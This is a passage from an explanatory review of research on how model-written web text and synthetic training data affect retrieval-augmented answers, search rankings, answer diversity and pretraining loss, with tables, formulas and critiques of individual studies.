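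Druck and Smith seem to have tried to avoid exaggerating the effect. In pilot runs, collapse came faster with smaller models, with longer passages, and with raw answers instead of articles as references, and they left all three out of the final design. However, the largest experiment stopped a simulation once the answers had been paraphrases of each other for four rounds in a row, so it couldn't detect a later recovery.

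The biggest limitation is that no new human text entered the simulations. Druck and Smith left it out because it would have required too many extra assumptions. On the real web, people would keep writing about new streamers, and some of those pages would compete with the self-authored articles. The researchers also excluded factual questions, for which ten identical answers may be what a user wants, so the results concern variety more than truth.

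### The influence of a single article

The first swap in Replace One changes only one of the five to ten references. After that swap, 22.8% of the entity questions had collapsed, nearly as many as the 28.7% in Replace All, where every reference was self-authored. For editorial questions, the figures were 50.9% and 64.9%, although many of those questions were already collapsed at the start.

The models cited the new article far out of proportion to its share of the references. On entity questions, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the self-authored references available to it, compared with 9.4% of the original references that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% of the human-written ones.

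To test whether the model cited self-authored articles more often because they were better references, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance and thoroughness. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. Among references with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of the 75 self-authored articles and only 13.3% of the 118 originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while AI authorship alone added nothing.

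So quality, at least as GPT-5.2 rates it, doesn't explain the gap. Druck and Smith suspect that the model is biased towards its own writing, but a re-analysis of another experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined the results for five models that had each written descriptions and also judged everyone's. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. But the models favored their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up. (Żatuchin is also affiliated with a vendor, Rankfor.AI.)

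*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), by contrast, found that when a model received one retrieved passage and one generated passage that disagreed, it tended to follow the generated one, usually most strongly if it had written that passage itself. Żatuchin notes that a passage the model wrote also restates the model's existing answer, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the model's own style from a preference for that answer.

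The same problem affects *RAG Collapse*. A self-authored article contains the answer that the model has just given from nearly the same references, so the model is likely to agree with the article no matter who wrote it. Agreement would also explain why the AI-generated originals got no extra citations, since they shared the style but not necessarily the answer. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two explanations. They suggest testing articles that give a different answer or come from another model.

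Whether agreement or authorship causes the collapse affects which remedies could work. If agreement is the cause, a person who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an essay about them adds to the loop just as a machine-written article does. An AI-text detector would classify the essay as human and let it through. Even if authorship is the cause, a detector would have to catch nearly every machine-written article, since a single missed one can be enough to start a collapse.

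### Why accuracy hides the loss of independent sources

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the Korean search company NAVER, measured how quickly model-written pages take over search results in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages on each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, then wrote twenty articles per question in the style of content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic. Each article combined a random selection of the ten original pages. The researchers added the articles to the pool one at a time, until they made up two thirds of it.

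This isn't a full loop, because the articles didn't come from the system's own answers. It does isolate what happens when the index fills with competent rewrites:

| Model-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, keyword search | Answer accuracy | Share of top ten, language model as ranker | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
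| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

Ranking favored model-written text, so the odds that a top-ten result was model-written were about 1.5 to 3 times as high as in the pool. At the end, people had written a third of the pool but only a fifth of what the system read. The earlier formula for the effective grounding fraction should use the smaller share.

Accuracy held up because about 67% of the articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. The articles presumably did better because the writing model could compare several pages and pick the best-supported answer.

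But everything in the articles came from the same ten pages or from GPT-5-nano's memory. If eight of the top ten results are such articles, they look like eight more sources but don't provide eight more independent checks. Suppose five pages answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their authors worked independently. If all five agree, their answer is right almost 99% of the time. Five rewrites of one such page would also agree, but their answer would be right only 70% of the time. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how reliable an answer is when the pages agree.

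The loss of variety becomes visible when a source is wrong or the facts change. If an original page has the wrong opening date for a museum, twenty articles may repeat it. When the museum corrects the date, its one corrected page competes with twenty that repeat the error. A test made of questions that Google's top pages already answer well will rarely include such a case. A better test would count how many independent origins the top results have, or change a fact in the sources and measure how long the system takes to reflect it. Yu and colleagues inferred the loss of variety from the share of model-written pages and did neither of these things.

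In a hostile version of the simulation, the articles contained plausible but false names and numbers. These articles took 14% to 24% of the top ten places with keyword search and less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. The answering model almost never cited them, but accuracy with keyword search still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. GPT-5-nano wrote the articles without seeing the original pages, so the ranker may have placed them low because they matched the questions less well, not because it detected the falsehoods.

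Yu and colleagues recommend checking pages before they enter the index, for example with a provenance graph, which records where a page's content came from. By a rough calculation, a check that blocked 80% of the model-written pages and wrongly blocked 10% of the human ones would cut the model-written share of the pool from 67% to 31%. With a ranker that doubles the odds of a model-written page, the model-written share of the top ten would fall from 80% to 47%. If the check caught only half of the model-written pages, the top ten would still be 69% model-written.

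A provenance graph could also help with pages whose authorship is unknown. If twenty articles draw on one page, a search engine could treat them as one source and fill the other places in its results with pages that have different origins. This could greatly reduce the share of model-written text in the top ten results, provided that other relevant pages exist, though the share in the index would stay the same. Rewording an article wouldn't evade this method, as it can the word-overlap filter in *Spiral of Silence*, because the reworded article would still have the same origin.

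### Whether search engines favor model-written text

Several of these results could come from a general bias in search software. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, published in 2024, reported that search methods based on neural networks tend to rank model-written text above human-written text. Later work suggests that the bias depends on how developers trained the software.

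Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with model-written versions with the same meaning. Five were trained mainly on examples that people had labeled as relevant or not. These favored model-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although nine of the differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight, trained without such labels or on broader mixtures of data, showed no consistent preference as a group, and four favored human text on most datasets.

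They then trained three of the unlabeled retrievers on a large labeled dataset, and all three shifted towards model-written text. Passages that people label as relevant tend to be smoother and somewhat more specific than the rest of the collection, and so does model-written text. A retriever that learns to judge relevance by these features will therefore rank model-written text higher. This also suggests a problem with another proposal by Yu and colleagues, a filter that flags unusually fluent pages with few attributions. If the filter relies too much on fluency, it will tend to remove the human pages that readers find most useful.

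In keyword search, the wording of the query seems to determine whether human-written or model-written documents rank higher. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that human-written documents ranked higher for human-written queries, and model-written documents ranked higher for queries that a model had rephrased. The software simply ranks documents higher when their vocabulary is similar to the query's. AI assistants often write their own search queries, so a keyword engine that is neutral when people use it could still favor model-written text when an assistant does.

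A model could also be biased when it reads the results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 to rate human passages and model-written versions of them. When asked about general quality, both models preferred the model-written versions. When asked how well a passage would help answer a particular question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference for either kind, and it favored true human passages over false ones it had written. LLaMA-2 still preferred model-written text, and on one dataset it favored its own false passages over true human ones. Both models are old, so this is weak evidence about current assistants, but it shows that the instructions can affect a model's ratings as much as the text does.

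Style bias probably wasn't the main reason that human text disappeared in *Spiral of Silence*. BGE, one of the search methods in that simulation, gave 81% to 86% of the top five places to model-written documents after the first batch. But in the paired comparison by Huang, Bi and colleagues, where both versions of a passage said the same thing, a retriever from the BGE family showed only small biases, in both directions. Unlike the paired passages, each model-written document in the simulation was written to answer the exact question, so ranking it first may have been correct.

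Neural retrievers represent each passage as a vector, a list of numbers. Huang, Bi and colleagues found a direction in this vector space that consistently separates model-written from human text. Removing that direction from the vectors cut the average style bias of five retrievers to between 10% and 67% of its original size, without retraining. Changing the training examples also reduced the bias, but it made the search results less accurate.

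Even completely removing a search engine's bias toward model-written text would only lower that text's share of the top results to its share of the index. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, that would reduce the model-written share of the top ten from 80% to 67%. To get below 67%, an engine would have to favor human-written text in its rankings or remove model-written pages from the index.

### Several models with one index

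Models trained on different data might keep each other's answers varied. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Web Dynamics* with three small models from American, Chinese and French companies. The models shared an index that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, divided almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin, and added one of them to the index.

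In the first round, one model wrote about the price and interest rates, another about companies such as PayPal adopting the technology, and the third about regulation and new digital currencies. By the last round, all three predicted, in almost the same words, "continued" or "growing" mainstream adoption, along with market volatility and security concerns. The distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to around 5.

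The models picked posts at random, so no search engine could have favored model-written text, and a shared index was apparently enough to produce the convergence. The evidence is thin because it comes from one question and a tiny index. The models also read more posts as the index grew, from 10 at the start to about 100 at the end, and larger samples would make their reading material more alike even if people had written all of it. Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself.

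Their setup gives a simple formula for the contamination of the index. With $A_0$ human posts at the start and $n$ models that each add one post per round, the model-written share after $t$ rounds is

$$c_t=\frac{nt}{A_0+nt}.$$

With three models and 20 initial posts, the share of posts written by models passes one half in round 7, reaches 90% in round 60 and continues towards 100%. The other simulations have the same built-in tendency wherever they keep adding model text and no human text.

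It's easy to extend the formula to include new human writing. If people add $h$ posts per round, the share becomes

$$c_t=\frac{nt}{A_0+(n+h)t},$$

which approaches $n/(n+h)$ instead of 100%. A single human post per round would keep the model-written share below 75%, and three would keep it below 50%. For comparison, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified about 16% of the sources cited by generative search engines as AI-generated, and Druck and Smith put the figure for ChatGPT at 43% in June 2026, on their own set of questions. The long-run result depends on whether people keep publishing at a steady rate relative to machines, which none of the four simulations examined.

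Another way to limit contamination is to search a dated archive. An index that closed in 2021, for example, would contain very little text from modern language models, and that share would never rise. It would work well for questions about the causes of the First World War, but it couldn't answer questions about this year's best Twitch streamers. A search engine could combine archived and live results by reserving some of the top places for archived pages. If 80% of the live results were model-written, giving five of the top ten places to the archive would reduce the overall share to about 40%.

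That might still not be enough to protect the answers. After controlling for quality, Druck and Smith measured citation rates of 38.2% for a model's own articles and 13.3% for everything else. At those rates, if the four model-written results were the model's own articles, they would receive about two thirds of the citations.

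## Evidence from deployed models and the live web

None of the retrieval simulations let people publish anything new, and most of the repeated-training experiments used small models. Companies that release models face both kinds of loop at full scale, because they train on a web that people and machines keep adding to and deliberately mix in trillions of tokens of synthetic text. Nobody designed this as an experiment, but it is the best available evidence on whether models get worse under real conditions.

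### Synthetic text in released models

The most detailed disclosures about training data come with models whose weights anyone can download. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 19.7 trillion tokens for Upstage's Korean-focused model. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for the corpus, equal to about 23% of the total. Training moved from broad, noisy text to more selective material, and the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases.

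The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of text in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The total is several times what Niklaus and colleagues generated for their trials.

The chipmaker NVIDIA gives more detail about its methods in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the best web pages. This time it also rephrased the second-best tier, taken from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, using five prompts and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA also used a larger Qwen3 model to rewrite all of its raw Python code, then checked the results for syntax errors and ran a linter, a program that flags poor style and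 likely mistakes.

NVIDIA kept original pages in the training data alongside the rewrites. The snapshots go back to 2013, so much of the source text is older than ChatGPT.

The synthetic share of the training data is harder to determine. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a much larger NVIDIA model, reports that web pages made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Both figures combine original and rewritten pages, so readers can't calculate the grounding fraction from them.

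Repetition complicates the count further. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data came mostly from NVIDIA's public releases. Its training data repeated the best and the synthetic tiers several times and left out the large pools of medium-quality pages, so a rewrite can count several times and an ordinary page not at all. *It's All Training* goes furthest, with a fully synthetic recipe in which natural text can reach the student model only through a generator.

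### Who supplies the answers

Two of NVIDIA's datasets start from real documents but contain very different amounts of outside signal. For the first, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a Qwen3 model turn each one into a question, using the original context. When NVIDIA added these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40% to 50%.

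The second dataset has 4.3 million examples of scientific reasoning, about 32 billion tokens. A large Qwen3 model generated a difficult question inspired by a scientific passage, then answered the question without the passage. The passage therefore influenced the topic, but the answer came from the model's existing knowledge or reasoning. The filters NVIDIA describes for these answers dealt with stylistic quirks and length, so they would have let a well-written wrong answer through.

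After training had begun, NVIDIA also found that its filters had missed some unsuitable text. It had translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept those that its quality classifiers rated highly. Some of these pages turned out to be advertisements and everyday conversations. For the public release, NVIDIA used a language model to filter the translated data again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores. The mistake seems to have done little harm, but it shows that a developer can misjudge a large batch of data and notice only during training.

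Developers also generate training data with each other's models. The Korean company SKT used stronger open models as well as its own to generate new data, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report*. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on an NVIDIA dataset generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A company that uses this dataset trains its model on text from Qwen3 even if it never runs Qwen3 itself.

This is a self-training loop spread across an industry. It is safer than a closed loop in one respect, because each company adds its own real text and an outside generator has some information the student model lacks. But if Qwen3 consistently gets something wrong, several later models may learn the same mistake, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it.

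### The record of improvement

New models keep getting better despite all this synthetic text. The highest capability score from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 158.6 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro).

Benchmarks are an imperfect test for drift, partly because developers now generate training data that resembles them. NVIDIA made synthetic questions from the training portions of many public datasets, but not the test portions. In a trial, this raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6. Some of the GPQA gain may reflect practice with that type of question.

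The theory of drift is more directly about how well a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's own figures for base models, before the reinforcement learning that turns them into assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

Pretraining loss is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss in the TinyStories experiments. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like" (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

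*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models tested on the same held-out text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a turning point in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the annual improvement rose from 2% to 14%. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time.

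OpenAI's models have improved, lately at an increasing rate, which is strong evidence against the idea that collapse is inevitable once model-written text enters training data. By contrast, in Shumailov and colleagues' loop without real training text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 in nine generations, an increase of 0.34 in log-perplexity.

### Limits of the loss record

OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. Private code has the advantage of being less likely than a public web page to be in the training data. But compilers and test suites can check synthetic code, so a self-training loop should do best at programming. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code while forgetting minor historical figures or rare dialects.

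If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, a newer model might predict it better partly because it has trained on similar model-written code. A falling loss could then be a sign that OpenAI's models are learning from their own output.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises further doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, though the blog's author thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

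The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer fits the same code into 20% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have a 25% higher loss per token. If that happened here, the chart understates the progress made before 2026, and the true acceleration is less than sevenfold. But a tokenizer change wouldn't cause a sudden improvement two years later.

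Measuring bits per byte of text avoids this problem. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, uses this measure to compare several open models on held-out data:

| Model | Research papers | Private code | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.406 | 0.203 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.404 | 0.202 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.421 | 0.205 | 0.695 |

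Lower is better. NVIDIA's heavy use of rewritten text evidently didn't make Nemotron worse than its rivals at predicting research papers, and Nemotron was clearly better at mathematics. This fits the large rewriting trials, in which mathematics benefited from much higher synthetic shares than general text did. The comparison can't show whether Nemotron would have done better with more original pages, because the rivals differ from it in many other ways and may also have trained on a lot of synthetic text.

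### Progress without a control group

The same difficulty affects all the evidence from released models. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and neither the chart nor METR's fitted lines show that synthetic data caused any part of the fall in loss, which several other causes could explain.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026. It could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the timing well and requires nothing special from synthetic data.

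Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, come closer to separating the causes. They trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. But the data improvements included wider web scraping, cleaner extraction and stricter filtering, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of generated text. Their largest runs were also tiny by commercial standards.

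Much AI progress happens after pretraining. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. For open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that even when perplexity stays the same, capability rises about half as fast as at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

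Part of this progress may come from a different kind of grounding, because reinforcement learning often relies on checkers. That would support using test suites and proof checkers more than it would support using rephrased documents.

Fast progress can also hide drift. Suppose contamination and synthetic data raised OpenAI's loss by 0.02 a year while more computing power and better methods lowered it by 0.176. The loss would still fall by 0.156 a year, the figure METR measured, and the damage would be invisible until the other improvements slowed. To rule this out, a company would have to train two large models that differed only in whether their synthetic text came from real documents, then use each to generate synthetic text for its successor, and repeat this several times. The cost makes such an experiment unattractive to a company trying to release its next product.

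### AI-written text on the web

The state of the outside source is easier to observe. Druck and Smith cite their 2026 study with Paredes and colleagues, which found that AI now produces as many new articles as people do. Chavda, by contrast, estimated that one in ten sampled pages showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing.

Both could be right, because new articles are only a small part of what is online. If web text grows by 3% a year and models write half of the new text, the model-written share of all text rises by only about 1.5 percentage points a year at first. A developer who trains on more than a decade of Common Crawl is therefore much less exposed to model-written text than a search engine that ranks recent pages higher.

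ChatGPT's references show what such exposure might look like. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions and ran them through GPTZero, a commercial detector:

| Share of references classed as AI-generated | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Comparisons of products, people or places | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Editorial questions | 20.6% | 27.5% |

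The overall share rose by 3.8 points, less than either category on its own (4.7 and 6.9 points), because references for editorial questions, which are less often AI-written, made up more of the June sample. Most of the questions compare named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and are not typical of what people ask. Marketers have an incentive to fill the web with pages that answer such questions, so the figures are probably too high for a question about medieval history.

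They also count pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as AI-generated. Such a page could be a journalist's own reporting with a few paragraphs polished by a model, and most of its outside signal would then be intact.

### What detector errors do to the estimates

Druck and Smith's 95% intervals extend about one point either side of the overall figures, but they cover only the chance element in which references turned up. They don't include mistakes by the detector. Suppose it catches a fraction $s$ of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human ones. If it flags a share $m$ of all pages, the true share $p$ is

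$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a measured share of 42.7% corresponds to a true share of 44%, because the missed AI pages and the wrongly flagged human pages nearly cancel out. If it wrongly flagged 20% of human pages, the true share would be only 32%. Detector errors can distort low measurements more in relative terms. With the 5% error rate on human pages, a measured share of 10% would mean a true share of about 6%.

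The rise between January and June is more reliable than the level. Steady error rates multiply a real change by $s-f$, so the measured rise would be smaller than the real one. A false rise would occur only if something changed between the two dates, such as the detector being updated or people writing differently.

### Screening a whole collection

Developers may be able to clean a training set by scoring a whole collection of documents at once, as *SynthSentry* does, rather than judging each page. Averaging the scores makes small differences detectable. Suppose model-written documents score half a standard deviation higher than human ones on some measure. That difference is far too small to classify a single document, but if a tenth of a collection is model-written, the collection's average rises by 0.05 standard deviations. This shift is about 1.6 times the typical chance error in a sample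 of 1,000 documents, and five times in a sample of 10,000.

The method uses three measures:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is

Model-written text tends to have fewer rare phrases, and different models tend to find it similarly predictable. The method compares the collection's averages $f$ with the averages $\mu$ of text from before generative AI was widespread:

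$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the three measures normally vary, separately and together, so the score $s$ doesn't count the same difference twice.

Human writing can also be repetitive, especially in law, medicine and programming. With a simple threshold, the method raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. The rate came close to the target when the researchers calibrated each subject separately, set the threshold from repeated samples of clean text and used a more stable estimate of $\Sigma$. A developer would therefore need old text in every subject it wanted to screen. Text about recent events might also look unusual for reasons unrelated to AI.

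It is also unclear whether removing the flagged text helps. In a small training test, contamination did not reduce accuracy, so cleaning had no loss to reverse. The test did show a risk in removing more text than was contaminated. All the experiments were small, and none used contaminated text from a multi-generation loop. For now, *SynthSentry* provides stronger evidence that developers can detect contamination than that they should delete it.

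### Variety in models' answers

Loss and benchmark scores can improve while a model's answers become more alike. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this directly with 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each system up to 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as "write me an essay about" a historical event. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

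If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, their measure of diversity is

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

This is the effective number of different claims. Four claims that appear equally often give a score of 4. If one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6.

Diversity increased over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Like the loss record, this counts against a general decline. But all the systems had less variety than ordinary web pages. The top 40 Google results had an average diversity score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most varied system.

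Without retrieval, the systems averaged about 940, and giving them passages from the top 20 search results added about 657, an increase of 70%. Wright and colleagues ran their searches on January 1, 2026, the same month in which Druck and Smith classed 39% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated. So even a partly contaminated web added variety, at least on these historical and political topics. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit may depend on search collections remaining human-written. A single snapshot can't show whether the benefit will last, and the *RAG Collapse* simulations give a reason to keep measuring it.

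The measure doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so an invented claim adds variety just as a neglected fact does. This may help explain why small models scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material.

Retrieval added the most variety to general topics and to topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. The researchers searched from the United States, which probably left out many local sources.

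There was a related gap in what the models had learned in training. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse was true for none. Searching the English-language web again would do little to close that gap, because the missing claims are often in sources that the search doesn't reach.
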